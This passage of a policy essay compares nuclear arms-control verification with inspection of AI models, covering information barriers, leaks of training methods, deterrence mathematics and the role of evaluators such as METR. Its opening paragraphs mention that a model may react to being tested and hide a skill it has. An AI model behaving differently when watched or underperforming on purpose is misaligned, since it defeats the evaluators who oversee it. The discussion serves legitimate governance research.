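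Inspectors could rely less on staged tests by picking records of real work at random and checking how the model behaved. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is a step in this direction. However, real work may never include the rare situation that worries the inspectors, and the records may contain customers' secrets. A company with no customers would avoid the second problem because it could offer records of its internal work.

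Because a model can react to being tested, passing a fixed, sealed test doesn't prove that it will behave well. Tests of dangerous skills lose less of their value. A model may hide a skill, but it can't easily fake one it lacks, so a high score is still informative. Inspectors can also still count chips, compare fingerprints and read power meters, since none of these depends on how the model behaves.

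### Secrets that fit in a sentence

A fabric cover can protect a warhead's design because inspectors who glimpse the outline do not learn the exact dimensions. A country that had the dimensions would still need plutonium and factories. A useful AI training method may be much simpler. For example, an inspector might learn that giving a model a certain kind of problem late in training makes it far better at mathematics. The inspector could remember that without taking notes, and a competitor with enough chips could try it the next day.

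Limits on how much data leaves an enclave protect the weights but not a secret as small as one sentence. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a sentence of 100 letters holds about 100 bits. If an enclave held the developer's training records and released 20 bits in each round of testing, a test program designed to leak such a sentence could do so in five rounds.

Secrecy has failed before, even under much tighter security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord expects that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

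If Ord is right, inspectors would be only one of many ways for information to leak. Researchers who change jobs already take what they know to competitors, so a company that accepts this risk may lose little more by admitting a few evaluators. The argument is weaker between the United States and China, because fewer people move between their laboratories and a government may regard the same idea as a military secret.

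Managed access is weaker for AI than for warheads because it relies on showing people some things and not others. Companies can try to keep evaluators away from training methods, but METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic suggests that the methods and the evidence of risk can be hard to separate. Information barriers have less of this problem because a sealed computer can erase what it has read. They are therefore more useful for protecting methods than weights, which are too large for anyone to memorise.

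### Models that change every week

Warhead designs last for decades, so inspectors could use a template for years once both sides had accepted it. A developer may change its AI model every week, and every change produces a new fingerprint. Research on models also goes out of date quickly. For example, peralice wrote about models lacking a particular ability, and four days later tested Fable 5.2 and found that it had that ability.

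Rapid changes to a model make automated checks more expensive but don't prevent them. With FlashProve, for example, a developer could afford to prove a new version's test answers every week. Human evaluators would find it harder to keep up, because METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, in which a developer updating its model weekly would produce 11 new versions. Evaluators could check only updates that used more than an agreed amount of computation, but they would then miss a small round of fine-tuning that removed the model's safeguards.

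Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that AI may advance significantly while governments are still discussing how to limit it. A treaty that specified a test could be out of date before it came into force. The treaty could instead let a joint commission replace the test when necessary, but the commission would have to judge what each new test might reveal about the host, so the two sides would be negotiating more or less permanently.

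### Access that endangers the host

Inspections of warheads and AI models also differ in who the parties are and in the harm one can do to the other. Rival states spend enormous sums on weapons, even though both could save money by agreeing to build fewer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a host could remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough.

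Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance, they argue, may also learn how to attack the host or overtake it. An agreement has to give inspectors a good enough chance of detecting a violation to deter the host from cheating, without showing them so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep to the agreement. Sometimes no level of access does both.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

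Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. Together, the interwar and Cold War cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

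The argument is persuasive for Iraq. In other cases, it is hard to tell whether a government fears spying or wants an excuse to keep building weapons. Either motive could explain the Soviet objection to test-ban inspections in 1963.

Coe and Vaynman also set out the argument mathematically. Leaving out their allowance for the lower value of future benefits, the condition for deterring secret cheating is:

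$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\ \ge\ \lambda G-k$$

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the agreement to both sides, which is the most the inspecting side could offer the host for complying. G is how much better off the host would be if it succeeded than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

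Suppose, using invented figures, that S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 17% chance of detecting it. If the effort has a 20% chance of success, they need at least 44%. If the host cannot safely allow access that gives inspectors more than a 30% chance, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. Rapid progress in AI could make an agreement impossible in this way, because inspectors need more access when a secret project can succeed faster.

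How much a host risks by admitting inspectors depends on which other secrets are kept alongside the thing they want to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into weapons. These materials are made slowly in a few large plants, but enforcing a ban on weapons could require inspections of many military bases, where a small team might do the forbidden work quickly. Counting chips in a data centre is more like inspecting the plants, while finding out what a secret model can do is more like inspecting the bases.

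The risk is also lower in an open society where civilian companies own the relevant sites. American AI companies should therefore be easier to inspect than a military laboratory, but this advantage would shrink if the armed forces came to depend on the companies' models.

An information barrier is meant to avoid this trade-off by improving detection without exposing anything else. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two sides in Coe and Vaynman's model would always reach an agreement. Real governments may be less willing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be seriously open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce it.

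### When better monitoring makes things worse

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) says that improving one side of the trade-off can worsen the other, and thinks AI is especially prone to this. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor those runs. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing.

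Suppose the inspectors get better software for analysing records of chip use. They are more likely to spot an undeclared run, but they can also work out more about how the host trains its models. The host responds by releasing less data, which leaves the inspectors less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the inspectors' own country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which would again reveal more about the host's training methods.

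The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing. Inspectors could use power-meter readings to find forbidden training runs, but a rival could perhaps use the same readings to learn how often the host starts a large run and how many of those runs fail.

Daley's argument is strongest when inspectors take detailed records home and can reanalyse them with later software. It is less convincing when a sealed computer analyses the records on site, releases one agreed answer and deletes the rest. Better software outside the computer could then analyse only that answer, and both sides would have to approve any upgrade inside it. The feedback Daley describes therefore weakens monitoring by shared records but strengthens the case for information barriers.

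Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and both vulnerable. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive has little reason to warn its rival that it is pulling ahead. In that case, there would be no agreement to verify, even if the verification techniques worked.

### What could replace reciprocity

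*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University, tries to measure which agreements have the strongest verification by scoring 31 of them from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, with the most weight on the number of different checks and how much access inspectors get. The other features include whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover.

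| Agreement | Score | Main parties |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | United States and Soviet Union |
| New START | 56.84 | United States and Russia |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | United States and Soviet Union |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | Iran and six powers |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | North American and European states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Most states |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | States active in Antarctica, and others |
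| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Many states |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most frightening weapons but scores near the bottom, because its members never agreed on a system of inspections. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry explains the highest scores better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same reasons to demand strict inspections, and each could insist on them.

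The scores are a rough guide at best, because they came out of a two-day research event and the ranking depends on weights the team chose. The Iran deal also fits the explanation poorly. Only Iran had to accept new inspections, and it got sanctions relief in return. That exchange, rather than reciprocity, produced some of the strictest verification on the list. But the arrangement was fragile. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later cut back the inspectors' access.

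When METR inspects Anthropic, the inspection is not reciprocal, because METR has no advanced model of its own for Anthropic to inspect. METR can instead offer a verdict that the public may believe, which is worth much more to a company with a good record than to one with something to hide.

A reward might also persuade AI companies to admit evaluators. Governments and large customers could buy only from companies that do. Companies could also restore some reciprocity by each agreeing to inspections as long as its competitors do the same. The evaluator would then give each company assurance about its rivals without revealing their secrets.

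The other possibility is to require inspections by law, as governments did with chemical plants. Governments agreed to reciprocal inspections and then required their own companies to take part, even though a plant's owner does not get to inspect anyone else's plant in return. There is therefore precedent for outsiders checking a company under national law, but not for a nonprofit doing so at the company's invitation.

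The Lowy Institute adds that a country without advanced AI laboratories may be a more trustworthy verifier, because it has no companies of its own to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia but admits that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. METR also has the advantage of having no such laboratories. This addresses the host's fear of spying but gives the inspector no power over a host that refuses access.

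The difference in parties between arms control and AI considerably weakens managed access, because a host that gets nothing in return and has no legal duty to grant access can end it whenever the findings become inconvenient. The measuring techniques still work, since an enclave operates the same way whoever runs the test.

### The wider dispute over nuclear analogies

Some nuclear specialists think AI's leaders rely far too much on comparisons with nuclear weapons. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Gibbons quotes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) an essay on the analogy, according to which nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful general technology.

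Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray but finds one use for them, which is to show the danger of leaving so much to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest. Without such an ingredient, it is much harder to prevent most countries from acquiring AI. This is a smaller problem for verification, because inspectors can look for evidence of a violation without controlling every ingredient.

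Several critics of the nuclear analogy accept it for verification. Panda and McKeon call the analogy troubled but think it offers useful guidance in this area. Daley describes it as "methodological, not strategic", meaning that people working on AI can borrow ways of thinking about access, leaks and uncertainty without assuming that an AI race will unfold like the Cold War.

Hatz defends the analogy more broadly. The works in the review draw concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals from nuclear history, and none of these requires AI to be very similar to nuclear weapons. Even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a good reason to study the history, but copying a particular technique works only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respect that the technique relies on. Baker's case for optimism, for example, depends on chips being physical objects that inspectors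 can find and count.

The objection about public release is weaker for a company that has released nothing, such as SSI. An unreleased model resembles a warhead in the way that matters most for verification, because it stays in a guarded place under one owner's control and outsiders can learn about it only from the owner, an informant or spying.
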